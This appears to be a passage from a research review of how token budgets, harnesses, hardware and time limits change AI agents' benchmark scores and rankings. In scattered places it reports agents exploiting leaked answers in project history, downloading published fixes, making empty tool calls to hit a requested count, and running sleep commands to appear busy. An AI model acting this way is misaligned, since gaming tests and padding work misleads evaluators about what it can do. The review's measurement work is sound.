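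A few months later, a user told the team that some open models (models with downloadable weights) were probably scoring too low. The team found that open models often came close to the 20-call cap, and raised it to 200. DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%. Closed models' scores changed less, because those models had kept more closely to the instruction to stay within 20 calls. The scores under the 20-call cap had therefore partly measured how well a model rationed its calls.

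Dekoninck and colleagues maintain that the original test was fair, since every model had the same resources. But they object that it measured whether models could solve the problems within 20 tool calls, when they wanted to know whether models could solve them at all. The limit wasn't based on one that real users face, and although it had once been generous, models had since changed. In Pinchuk's four-minute contests, by contrast, working quickly was part of the skill under test.

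Some limits come from the provider, and the evaluator may not know about them. When MathArena tested the GLM models, a server between the evaluator and the model cut off requests that had been idle for several minutes. This caused failures on harder problems, where the model needed longer to think, until the GLM team told the evaluators to stream the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 kept hitting its 128,000-token maximum on a set of hard competition problems, and the provider didn't allow a higher one. It rarely reached the maximum with an old setting that the provider's software warned against using. A low score at the limit therefore doesn't always mean that the limit should be raised.

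### Adequate labour

Some METR researchers think the problem extends to many benchmarks. In joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs…*, a 2026 blog post, they argue that evaluators should give models "adequate" labour. That means letting a model spend tokens until its performance stops improving or, if cost matters, until the tokens cost more than paying a person to do the same task.

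One of the METR researchers' examples is WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. Each would probably take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars, while an agent's run costs at most a few dollars. Another is PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce research papers. In the original comparison, people scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. The researchers think giving agents less time was reasonable in April 2025, when the best agents stopped improving after a few hours, but that newer models would make better use of the extra time. They haven't run either test with larger budgets, so these are predictions.

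Their third example supports a different conclusion. In PostTrainBench, an agent has ten hours on one processor to improve a small language model by training it further. Several models stop on their own after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tend to score higher. As with the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested, a higher limit wouldn't help. Better elicitation, such as a prompt telling the agent to keep going, might help. But the link between longer runs and higher scores doesn't prove that, because agents may work longer when their approach is already going well.

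*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) gives reason to doubt this case for the same kind of work. It compares an agent that works by itself with one that draws on past experience and uses 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens. On easier targets, such as school mathematics and short programming problems, the extra tokens came with higher scores, mostly early in the run. On the hardest target, a set of competition mathematics problems, about 14 million extra tokens brought one more correct answer, which could have been chance. The agent used the tokens to refine its initial strategy when it needed a different one.

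### What the extra tokens buy

The case against fixed limits depends on how often models fail because they run out of budget, and McFadyen and colleagues recorded how each attempt ended. With correctness feedback on Terminal-Bench, 34.2% of attempts failed and 13.2% of all attempts ran out of tokens, which accounts for about 39% of the failures. On SWE-Bench Pro, 31.3% of attempts failed but only 0.3% of all attempts ran out of tokens, or about 1% of the failures. Nearly all the other failed attempts there ended because the model kept submitting the same wrong answer. A language model judged whether the answers were the same, so it may have ended some attempts too soon. The budget could be hiding a good deal of what models can do on Terminal-Bench, but very little on SWE-Bench Pro at 30 million tokens.

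More work can make results worse. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) made agents keep working until their history reached a set length, restarting them for each length. The tasks included coding problems from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, but in some cases it fell from the start. Agents sometimes solved a problem in a short run and got it wrong in a longer one, partly because the growing history interfered with reasoning that had been correct and partly because results vary from run to run.

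Li and colleagues' results don't directly contradict the institute's. They scored the answer an agent ended with, so an agent could lose a point by abandoning a correct answer, whereas in the institute's score curve it keeps the point. They also tested older models, and measured the length of the history an agent had to read rather than the total tokens over a run. Qwen3-235B, for example, stopped improving reliably on search tasks at a history of 112,000 tokens, before it was long enough for the institute's harness to start summarising. Summaries may not solve the problem, however. When Li and colleagues had two models summarise their progress, accuracy still levelled off or fell on coding and tool-use tasks. Advice from GPT-5 raised the coding scores but didn't prevent the decline.

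Counting any correct submission as a success also raises the models' scores above what a user would experience, because a user who receives twelve different answers doesn't know which one is right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct repair kept it. This can be true only of the last submission, since the first was right less often than the best of the series. For software repair, then, the high-budget scores are reasonably close to what a user would get by taking the final answer.

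Extra tokens could also raise scores by allowing more guesses instead of deeper work. To test this, McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short attempts were already ahead at about 219,000 total tokens, and at the full budget they scored 60.6% against 41.7%. On code, the single long attempt did better over most of the range, because a coding agent needs a fairly long run to make progress and at smaller budgets each of the ten attempts was too short. The short attempts caught up between 5 and 10 million tokens on Terminal-Bench, where they led by 6.3 points at the full budget, and between 23 and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, where they led by 2.8.

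Repeated tries matter more in METR's own example. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks, the METR researchers expected scores to level off as they spent more, but the scores didn't. However, their graph counts separate attempts, and joelbkr acknowledges in a note that the score within a single attempt usually does level off over time. In reply, joelbkr says that a harness could run many attempts one after another and keep the best, because agents on RE-Bench can usually see their score as they work.

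Extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one is best. Li and colleagues found that going from one attempt to four raised the chance of at least one success by about half, but when models had to choose among their own attempts, they often failed to pick the correct one. In software projects, good tests make that choice easier. Without them, the share of problems solved at least once overstates how often a user would get a correct solution.

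Runs with large budgets also cost much more than the tests in the previous section. UK AISI's runs with 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, whereas Pinchuk's whole suite cost about $10. Irregular suggests judging a budget by its cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten attempts at $1 each produce one success, ten at $4 produce five, and ten at $10 produce six. The cost per success falls from $10 to $8 and then rises to about $17. UK AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success on hard hacking tasks also fell and then rose as budgets grew.

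A company choosing a coding agent has little reason to test far beyond the cheapest point, but doing so makes sense for an institute studying what a well-funded attacker could do with the model, because such an attacker might be willing to pay $17 for a success.

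## The case that a score belongs to the whole test system

A bigger budget removes one limit on a model, but the harness and the machine it runs on can still hold the model back. According to the third view, no harness or machine is neutral, so a score describes the model, harness and machine together. Lewis (2026) argues in *Same Model, Different Harness* that evaluators should treat the model and harness together as what they are testing.

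Harnesses differ a lot. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) compared the source code of 13 harnesses and found that they give the model between 0 and 37 tools and, between them, have seven ways of shortening a history that has grown too long. With the harness that has no tools, the user has to find the relevant files. Two published scores for the same model may therefore come from runs in which the model was given different text at every step.

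### Six sizes of machine

Some of the clearest evidence concerns hardware. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a February 2026 experiment in which the company ran one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings that differed only in computing resources. Scores under the most and least generous settings differed by 6 points.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 specifies how much memory and processing power each task should get. The software that runs the tasks has separate settings for the amount it reserves for a task and the ceiling at which it shuts the task down. Anthropic had used the specified amount for both, so if a task specified 2 gigabytes of memory, a brief spike to 2.1 would end the attempt. The provider behind the official leaderboard allows such spikes, which is partly why Anthropic's scores didn't match the leaderboard's.

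Raising the ceiling to three times the specification cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score rose by only about 2 points, which could be chance (p = 0.40). Most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway.

Above that level, the extra resources began to help the model solve tasks. Between three times the specification and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4 points. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, more than 2 points of the increase would remain unexplained. Anthropic attributes these to heavier methods that the agent could now use, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive test suites.

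One of the tasks is to fit a Bayesian network, which is a model of how some variables affect the probabilities of others. Some models start by installing Python's standard data-science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the machine runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only what comes with Python, which needs much less memory. Whether installing the packages makes a model fail the task therefore depends on the memory limit. Either limit is reasonable, since some users have small machines and others have large ones.

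This experiment shows that hardware can change a score, but not that it changes which model scores highest. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction, but of varying size, on its other models, and it hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. The effect also depends on the tasks. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, probably because those tasks need fewer resources.

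Hardware can also use up a model's time. *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), a study by an Amazon team, found that when several Terminal-Bench tasks run on one machine, they share its network connection and downloads take longer. Nearly every task needs to download something, so the agent has less of its time limit left for the problem itself.

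### Answers within reach

The contents of the test environment can matter more than its size, and they can change a ranking. The public version of SWE-Bench Pro set each software project back to the point before a repair, but the files still contained the project's later history, including the repair. An agent could find the answer by looking through that history.

Gupta and colleagues ran the same models with and without that later history. Removing it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.5% to 50.6%, but Claude Opus 4.5's only from 54.6% to 53.7%. The newer model went from about 3 points ahead to about 3 points behind because it had inspected the history more often.

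Internet access causes a similar problem. Liu and Han (2026) threw out their early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?* after finding that the agent had downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models. If one evaluator allows internet access and another blocks it, their scores could differ widely even with equally good harnesses.

Evaluators can repair these faults, and a defender of fixed limits would say they should. The memory limit is harder to settle because it has no correct value.

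### Three harnesses and fifty tasks

Harnesses are harder to judge than hardware because they affect both the score and the amount of work done to get it. In July 2026, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three harnesses: Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. Each model-harness pair attempted the same 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, an extended version of Terminal-Bench, with 900 seconds per task.

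The harnesses ran under different limits. Goose and OpenHands-SDK stopped after 40 turns, but the evaluation software offered no way to set a turn cap for OpenCode, so it had only a time limit. About 12% of OpenCode's runs reached 40 turns with Qwen, and about 29% with MiniMax. The harnesses may also count turns differently, so even the same cap wouldn't have guaranteed equal treatment.

The harness made little measurable difference to the pass rate. For the same model, the gaps between harnesses ranged from 0 to 8 points. The largest was four tasks out of 50, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18 points. (The paper's count of failures by type implies fewer solved tasks in four of the six combinations and a largest gap of 10 points, but its breakdown by kind of task agrees with the 8-point figure.)

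OpenCode reportedly used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose with either model. With Qwen, the figures were about 1.1 million and 28,000. That ratio may be too high, because Goose's figure works out at roughly 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for a harness that has to send the model its instructions and history each time. Vats and Golev took Goose's total from a different kind of record and acknowledge that token accounting may explain some of the gap. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, whose tokens they counted by the same method, differ by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8.

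A study by Liu and Han helps explain why the gaps in pass rate are hard to interpret. They ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and repeated runs without changing anything. In a typical comparison on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness reversed the result on 13% of tasks, the same share as running the same harness again. Changing the model reversed the result on 26%.

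With 45 tasks, Liu and Han's method would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time. An 8-point gap on 50 tasks, each attempted once, is therefore weak evidence that the harnesses differ, and it isn't evidence that they are equal either. With a larger set of 445 tasks, Liu and Han ruled out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses.

Even a large test can mislead if the evaluator runs it only once. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap that anyone who saw only that run would have reported as a harness effect.

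### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that, on long tasks, the choice of harness often affects the score at least as much as the choice of model when the models are about equally capable. On one SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a shared harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a gap of 9.5 points. These figures come from a leaderboard rather than a controlled experiment, so other conditions, such as internet access, may also have differed.

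Zhang, Xu and colleagues also state what would prove them wrong: an experiment that varies both the model and the harness and finds that scores vary more between models. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, published something close to this in October. They ran three open models in three harnesses on 642 repaired tasks, with 50 minutes per task and no internet access. The percentages of tasks solved were:

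| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

Dan and colleagues then split up the variance, a measure of how much the 5,778 pass-or-fail results differed. The task accounted for 31.7% of it, the model for 2.65% and the harness for 0.29%. Particular pairings of model and harness accounted for another 0.36%. The remaining 65% was run-to-run variation that none of these explained.

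The harness explains very little of the variance in single-attempt results, and the model's share is small too, because whether an attempt succeeds depends mostly on the task and on chance. Average scores are easier to interpret. The three harnesses scored between 92.2% and 95.2% when averaged over the models, and the three models scored between 88.5% and 97.1% when averaged over the harnesses. The range for models is nearly three times as wide, and because variance grows with the square of a difference, the model's share is about nine times as large.

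This result counts against Zhang, Xu and colleagues' claim by the test they proposed. But their claim covers only models of similar ability, and most of the difference between models comes from Inkling, which is clearly weaker than the other two. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are a fairer comparison. Their scores differ by 0.6 to 1.9 points in the same harness, while changing the harness changes GLM-5.3's score by 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by 1.7. GLM-5.3 is ahead in Pi and behind in the other two harnesses. For this pair, the harness affects the score about as much as the model does, mainly because both effects are small.

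These tasks are also unlikely to reveal large harness effects, because a model that already solves 97% of them has little room to improve. Each combination attempted each task only once, so the unexplained 65% mixes luck with any tendency of a harness to do well on particular tasks. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of harness rarely matters for strong models on tasks they nearly always solve, but it doesn't show whether the choice matters on harder tasks.

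### One harness for 66 published scores

Another test of the system view is whether a single harness can match scores that companies obtained in different harnesses. Gupta and colleagues tried this with their own harness, Simple Strands Agent. They compared its results with 66 published scores on four coding benchmarks, running each benchmark five times per model. They reproduced 44 scores, meaning the published figure fell within their 95% interval, and exceeded another 17. They fell 2 to 4 points short of the other five.

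The result suggests that most models score roughly what their developers report when run with a competent harness. If published scores depended heavily on specially built harnesses, a general harness should have fallen short of those scores much more often.

Gupta and colleagues did vary the harness slightly between models, however. They told Claude models to aim for a certain number of tool calls, such as 50 or more. Gemini and Grok models often responded to the same prompt by making empty calls until they reached the number, so the researchers instead told those models to use tools as much as possible. They gave GPT models an editing tool in a format suited to them. One Grok model did better with separate tools for viewing and editing files, and without line numbers. These changes are small, but an evaluator who required an identical setup for every model couldn't make them.

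The 17 higher scores also support the system view, because a different setup changed the result in each case. Gemini 3 Flash scored 63.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under the benchmark's usual limits, against a published 47.6%. Kimi K3 scored 77.0% on Deep-SWE, a set of larger repairs, against a published 67.5%. Not all such gains come from a better harness. Qwen3-Coder Next beat its published SWE-Bench Pro score by 13 points, but fell slightly below it once Gupta and colleagues removed the project history that contained the answers.

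### When the harness changes the score

Harnesses affect scores most when something stops the model's work from continuing or reaching the grader. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) tested GLM 5.1 on 350 repair tasks in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. The model solved 19.3% with a minimal connection between OpenClaw and the benchmark, and 71.2% with a complete one. The grader couldn't apply 69.1% of the code changes submitted through the minimal connection, so the low score had little to do with the model's ability.

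A harness can also change how much a limit lowers a score. Lewis tested one model on 169 tasks with two configurations of the same harness. One kept the whole history and stopped when it filled the model's context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. The other shortened old tool results and warned the model when it was repeating itself. With a window of about 20,000 tokens, the first configuration solved 43 tasks and the second solved 72, a difference of 17 percentage points. With a window of about 262,000 tokens, they solved 102 and 101.

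Liu and Han found a similar problem with the length of single responses. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set. When a response reached the output cap, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. Reaching the cap ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and 33 of them failed. With a higher cap, its successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. This is consistent with the cap lowering OpenCode's score, but it could be chance.

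However, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent when both used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks but by less than 2 on the larger set. How two harnesses compare with one model is therefore weak evidence of how they would compare with another.

Weaker models' scores may depend more on the harness. When Zheng and colleagues ran seven general-purpose harnesses with the same one-hour limit, GLM 5.1 scored between 62.9% and 73.1%, while Qwen 3.6-flash, which scored lower in every harness, ranged from 38.5% to 62.8%. Inkling also varied the most in Dan and colleagues' experiment. But Qwen3.8-27B lost more in OpenCode than the weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so this is only a tendency.

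When the harness works properly with the model and no limit restricts the run, the choice of harness mainly affects cost. On the 45 hardest tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much to run in Claude Code as in OpenCode. It solved 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, a difference that could be due to chance. The simplest harness isn't always the cheapest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used more tokens in mini-SWE-agent than in Claude Code, even though mini-SWE-agent sends only about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step and Claude Code sends about 16,600. This is because the model took an average of 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code.

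A difference in token use can become a difference in score when the evaluator sets a tight limit. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, but its scores in the two harnesses were within two points of each other. A cap of 2 million tokens per task would probably have stopped many more runs in mini-swe-agent than in Pi, and the model would have looked much worse in mini-swe-agent.

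## Whether time limits change which model comes out ahead

Most people read a benchmark to find out which model is better. If every sensible time limit gives the same ranking, evaluators can choose a limit for convenience and apply it to all models with little harm. Otherwise, the choice of limit partly determines which model ranks first.

Suppose model A leads model B by g points when neither has a limit, and a limit then costs A L_A points and B L_B points. A's lead under the limit is

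g − (L_A − L_B)

If a time limit lowers both models' scores by the same amount, the lead stays the same. If it lowers them by different amounts, the lead grows or shrinks. The order reverses only if the leading model's loss exceeds the other's by more than the original lead. A limit can therefore easily reverse a close ranking, but it reverses a wide one only if it affects the two models very unevenly.

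### Thirteen models with and without limits

All three outcomes appear in results from Amazon. Gupta and colleagues ran 13 closed models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 five times each, with and without the benchmark's memory and time limits. They say removing the limits raised scores by roughly 5 to 10 points, but the gains for individual models ranged from 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to 11.9 for GPT-5.2, with an average of 5.6.

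| Model | Score with limits (%) | Score without limits (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1 | 80.7 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6 | 79.1 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1 | 76.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7 | 74.6 | 11.9 |

The time limits lowered GPT-5.3's and GPT-5.4's scores by similar amounts, so the lead between them changed by only about a point. They lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score much more than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which cut Opus's lead over Gemini from 7.1 points to 1.8. Opus also led GPT-5.3 by 2.5 points without limits, but its score fell 3.6 points more than GPT-5.3's with them, which put it 1.1 points behind.

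That last reversal could be chance, because each score has a margin of error of about 4 points. The 13 models form 78 pairs, and 8 pairs changed order. None of those 8 had a clear leader both with and without time limits. The results are good evidence that limits change the gaps between models, but weak evidence that they change the order.

Most of the gain came from a few tasks that repeatedly timed out, and Gupta and colleagues name five of them. With 89 tasks in total, a model that went from always failing those five to always solving them would gain 5.6 points, as much as the average model did.

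Gupta and colleagues also removed the memory limits, so extra time may not explain the whole gain. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Benchmarks as Software*. They repaired 28 of the benchmark's tasks, including all five that Gupta and colleagues name, to produce Terminal-Bench 2.1. For two of those five, the only repair was more memory, and average pass rates rose only slightly, from 15.0% to 18.3% and from 8.3% to 10.0%. Extra time is therefore the likelier reason for the gains Gupta and colleagues found on those two tasks, though the two teams tested different sets of models.

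### A sweep from four minutes to eight hours

*OWE-Bench*, which the company Mercor published in November 2026, provides much stronger evidence of a reversal because it tested the same models at eight different limits. Its 26 tasks come from experts in software, physical engineering, machine learning and scientific computing. One task is to make a database faster, and another is to design an electric aircraft. The tasks allow between 4 and 18 hours each, with a median of 8 hours.

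The tasks have no pass mark. A grader gives the finished work a reward r, which becomes a score of

(r − b) / (c − b)

where b is the reward for the starting solution and c is an estimate of the best attainable reward. Scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1. In aircraft design, b is 0.227 and c is 1, so a reward of 0.545 gives a score of about 41%.

Each task had eight time limits, doubling from 1/128 of its full time to the full time. Six models attempted every task four times at each of the seven shorter limits and eight times at the full one. Only the limit and the time stated in the instructions changed. When time ran out, the grader scored whatever the model had produced. The table shows the four strongest models' results at six of the eight limits, along with what each limit equals for an eight-hour task.

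| Share of the full limit | Time on an eight-hour task | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 4 minutes | 8.1 | 2.9 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| 1/32 | 15 minutes | 14.7 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 4.9 |
| 1/8 | 1 hour | 27.6 | 22.1 | 26.6 | 14.4 |
| 1/4 | 2 hours | 32.3 | 34.1 | 32.1 | 21.4 |
| 1/2 | 4 hours | 38.6 | 43.5 | 37.2 | 31.6 |
| Full | 8 hours | 44.2 | 54.6 | 41.2 | 41.6 |

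OpenAI's two models, Astra and Sol, would rank first and second with an eighth of the full time limit, but Anthropic's Fable would lead by more than ten points with the full limit. The order changes at roughly a fifth of the limit, or about 1.7 hours for an eight-hour task.

This reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. At the full limit, the 95% interval for Fable's lead over Astra runs from 3.7 to 17.1 points. At a sixteenth of the limit or less, Fable beat Astra on at most 4 of the 26 tasks. The result supports Pinchuk's view that producing a quick baseline and improving it are different capabilities. Astra is better at producing the baseline, while Fable gains more from improving it.

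### How the models use their time

The two companies' models used their time differently. Astra and Sol used between 95% and 106% of every limit. Runs could go slightly over because the harness checked the clock only between turns. Both models often ran long commands in the background and kept working while they waited. The Claude models stopped on their own before the limit, Fable after 82% to 88% of the time and Opus after 60% to 75%. They ran fewer background jobs, and at the longer limits they spent about half their time waiting for commands to finish.

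Fable scored lower than Astra at the short limits, but not because it was cut off more often. At an eighth of the full limit, 27% of Astra's runs ran out of time, compared with only 2% of Fable's.

The unused time cannot explain the whole gap either. At an eighth of the limit, Fable used 85% of its time. Using all of it would have been about a quarter of a doubling, and a full doubling from there added 12 points, so Fable might have gained about 3 points, but it was 5.5 points behind. By the same reasoning, Opus, which trailed Sol by 12 points, might have recovered 3 or 4. Waiting for commands may account for some of the rest.

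These habits also don't fully explain why the Claude models improved faster at longer limits. Going from half the time limit to the full limit added 11.1 points for Fable and 10.0 for Opus, compared with 5.6 for Astra and 4.0 for Sol. Part of the reason is that Fable used more tokens, averaging 211 million per task at the full limit, while Astra averaged 89 million. Astra scored higher than Fable at every token count that Astra's runs reached, so Astra would probably have come first with a budget of 89 million tokens.

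A spending limit could give the opposite result. At the full time limit, Fable's runs cost an average of $105 and Astra's cost $235. Astra never averaged more than 44.2% at any limit, so with $105 to spend per task, Fable would probably come out well ahead. Sol scored best over most of the range below about $50. However, the models had no token or spending limits and might have behaved differently with them.

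### Telling the model how long it has

The usual way to check a time limit's effect is to count the runs it stopped. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* does this for its smaller model. Limits on time and tool calls together stopped about 1.5% of that model's runs, so the paper concludes that making the agent faster could help at most that share of runs. This is correct if the model works the same way whatever the limit is, but some models work differently when the limit changes.

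*OWE-Bench* tested how time limits affect Claude Opus 5.5's scores. On the aircraft task, researchers told the model it had either four or eight hours and kept the task and tools the same. It scored 14.3 points higher with eight hours (95% interval 8.2 to 20.7), even though 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. On a storm-surge forecasting task, it scored 7.1 points higher with eight hours, and 40 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four. No run in either comparison reached its limit.

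In the aircraft runs, Opus could test its design on twelve practice flights before submitting it. The records show that it typically made the twelfth flight after 79 minutes when it had eight hours, and after 51 minutes when it had four. In both cases it usually submitted its design 15 to 20 minutes later, often with hours left. Opus hurried through its flights under the four-hour limit, although it had more than enough time to make them at the slower pace.

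Doubling the limit again, to sixteen hours, raised Opus's aircraft score by another 10.8 points, though the interval is wide, from 2.1 to 19.3. GLM-5.3 worked for about 1.6 hours under both the eight-hour and sixteen-hour limits, and its score stayed the same. The longer limit therefore widened the gap between the two models, even though neither ever ran out of time.

A few of the eight-hour runs continued past four hours, so some of the gain may come from the extra time itself. But the stated limit is clearly part of the test conditions for Opus, which somewhat weakens the case for fixed limits. Zhang and colleagues' agents used at most 15% of a two-hour limit on average, which suggested that a one-hour limit would have given nearly the same scores. That might be wrong if those agents also pace themselves by the limit.

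It also shows that re-scoring long runs at a shorter limit can mislead for some tasks. Most of Opus's eight-hour aircraft designs were finished by the fourth hour, so re-scoring them at four hours would make the shorter limit appear to have little effect. But runs with a real four-hour limit scored 14.3 points lower. Re-scoring worked well on two other tasks, concrete-building design and the layout of functions in a program, because the work halfway through a full-length run was about as good as the final result of a half-length run. Re-scoring may be reasonable for some tasks, but evaluators need to check it with real runs at the shorter limit.

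### One long run or two short ones

An evaluator could also divide a fixed amount of time into several attempts. *OWE-Bench* compared one full-length run with two half-length runs on five tasks, using Opus and Sol. From each pair of half-length runs, the evaluators submitted the one that did better on the task's practice cases. They repeated each arrangement 48 times for each model and task, for a total of 1,440 runs.

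The single long run scored 5.7 points higher than the run chosen from two half-length runs. One half-length run scored 9.7 points below a full-length run, and choosing between two recovered 4.0 of those points. Even when the choice was made with knowledge of the final grades, the short runs were 3.4 points behind. The long run won by about 13 points when the task was to train a language model to handle longer texts, but the two arrangements tied on program layout and on filling gaps in satellite images.

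McFadyen and colleagues found that ten short attempts eventually beat one long attempt on code. The two results are compatible. McFadyen and colleagues used tasks that a model either solves or doesn't, and gave credit if any attempt succeeded. The short attempts won only when each was long enough to finish the task. On the engineering tasks, a model could keep improving its solution, and many solutions were still improving when the half-length runs ended.

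On these five tasks, halving the time limit lowered Opus's score by about 11 points and Sol's by about 8.5, which are similar amounts. Across all 26 tasks, it lowered Opus's score by 10 points and Sol's by only 4, so the choice of tasks can determine whether a shorter limit changes the gap between two models.

### A harness gap that was mostly about speed

The Claude models rarely ran out of time in *OWE-Bench*, but timeouts are much more common on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Buchanan and colleagues found that they accounted for over half of failed attempts. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% in Claude Code, though each harness ran different models. About 12% of timed-out attempts still passed, because the grader checked whatever the agent had left behind.

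Buchanan and colleagues then gave some of the agents up to 32 times the usual limit, so 15 minutes became eight hours. Under the usual limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard harness. The longer limit removed most of that gap and cut GPT-5.4 mini's gap from about 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had therefore lowered their scores mostly by slowing them down.

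This comparison of harnesses also matters for ranking models, because twenty points is more than the difference between first and ninth place in Gupta and colleagues' results with time limits. An evaluator who ran every model in Terminus-2 for fairness would penalise GPT-5.4 heavily under the usual time limit, and might penalise another company's model much less. The choice of harness would matter far less with a longer limit.

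Extra time helped some models more than others. Small open models such as Qwen 3.5 9B solved many more tasks when given more time, but levelled off at a lower share of tasks than the stronger models. Longer limits also nearly eliminated timeouts for most agents, so most remaining failures had other causes.

Faulty tasks may also partly explain why one model appears to overtake another when given more time. GLM 5.1 solved most of the tasks it could solve much sooner than the other models did. On the original tasks, GPT-5.4 still finished ahead of it when both had plenty of time. On the repaired tasks, GLM 5.1 solved eight more and finished ahead of GPT-5.4.

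### Where the order held

Even in the *OWE-Bench* sweep, most of the ranking stayed the same. Of the 15 pairs among the six models, 12 never reversed. Fable was always ahead of Opus, and Astra was never behind Sol, though they tied at 1/32 of the full limit. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat GLM-5.3 at all eight limits, by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Both were far behind the other four models at the full limit, and neither came first at any limit.

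All three reversals were between an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. Fable's reversals against Astra and Sol were the clearest, while Opus passed Sol by only 0.4 points at the full limit. This fits the explanation that a company's models share a working style. But in Gupta and colleagues' results, pairs from the same company changed order about as often as other pairs. Working style probably matters most when models have hours to plan and can always improve their solution further.

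Rankings also barely changed when Sayeedi and colleagues tested program run limits and when Zhou and colleagues re-scored results at lower time caps, but neither team both gave models less time to think and told them about the shorter limit.

Asking a model to work longer often doesn't change its score. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave three agents 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks and asked them to work for a stated time. There was also a hidden cutoff, but it was set late enough that it rarely mattered. The longest time requested for each task was typically 16 times the shortest. Each agent scored the same under both requests on nearly two thirds of the tasks, and scored higher under the longest on only about a quarter.

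The agents differed greatly in how closely they followed the requested working time. When the requested time was 16 times longer, GPT-6 Astra worked about 12 times longer, GPT-5.6 Sol 5 times and Claude Fable 5.1 only 1.9 times. Running Astra in Claude Code and Fable in Codex changed these results much less than changing the model did, so the difference comes mainly from the models. But an agent could work until the requested time without making progress. Of 49 Astra runs that finished on time on agentic tasks, 24 ended with the agent checking earlier work again, and 14 ended with it running a sleep command after it had apparently finished.

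The type of task probably explains why Fable's result seems to contradict the *OWE-Bench* finding that Claude models adjust to the limit. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's estimates imply that asking Fable to work 16 times longer would make it work about 8.5 times longer on open-ended tasks, such as building a program or optimising a solution, but only about 1.6 times longer on other tasks. All the *OWE-Bench* tasks are open-ended. The two studies also used different versions of Fable, and a request to work for an hour isn't the same as a one-hour limit.

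### From engineering projects to short problems

Because of this difference between types of task, the engineering results may not apply to short code-reasoning problems. Someone designing an aircraft can always try another wing design, while a model predicting the output of a ten-line function has nothing left to improve once it has the right answer. In one of Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's runs, Fable had its answer to a science question about 20 seconds into a 75-second request, then kept checking the clock until the time was up.

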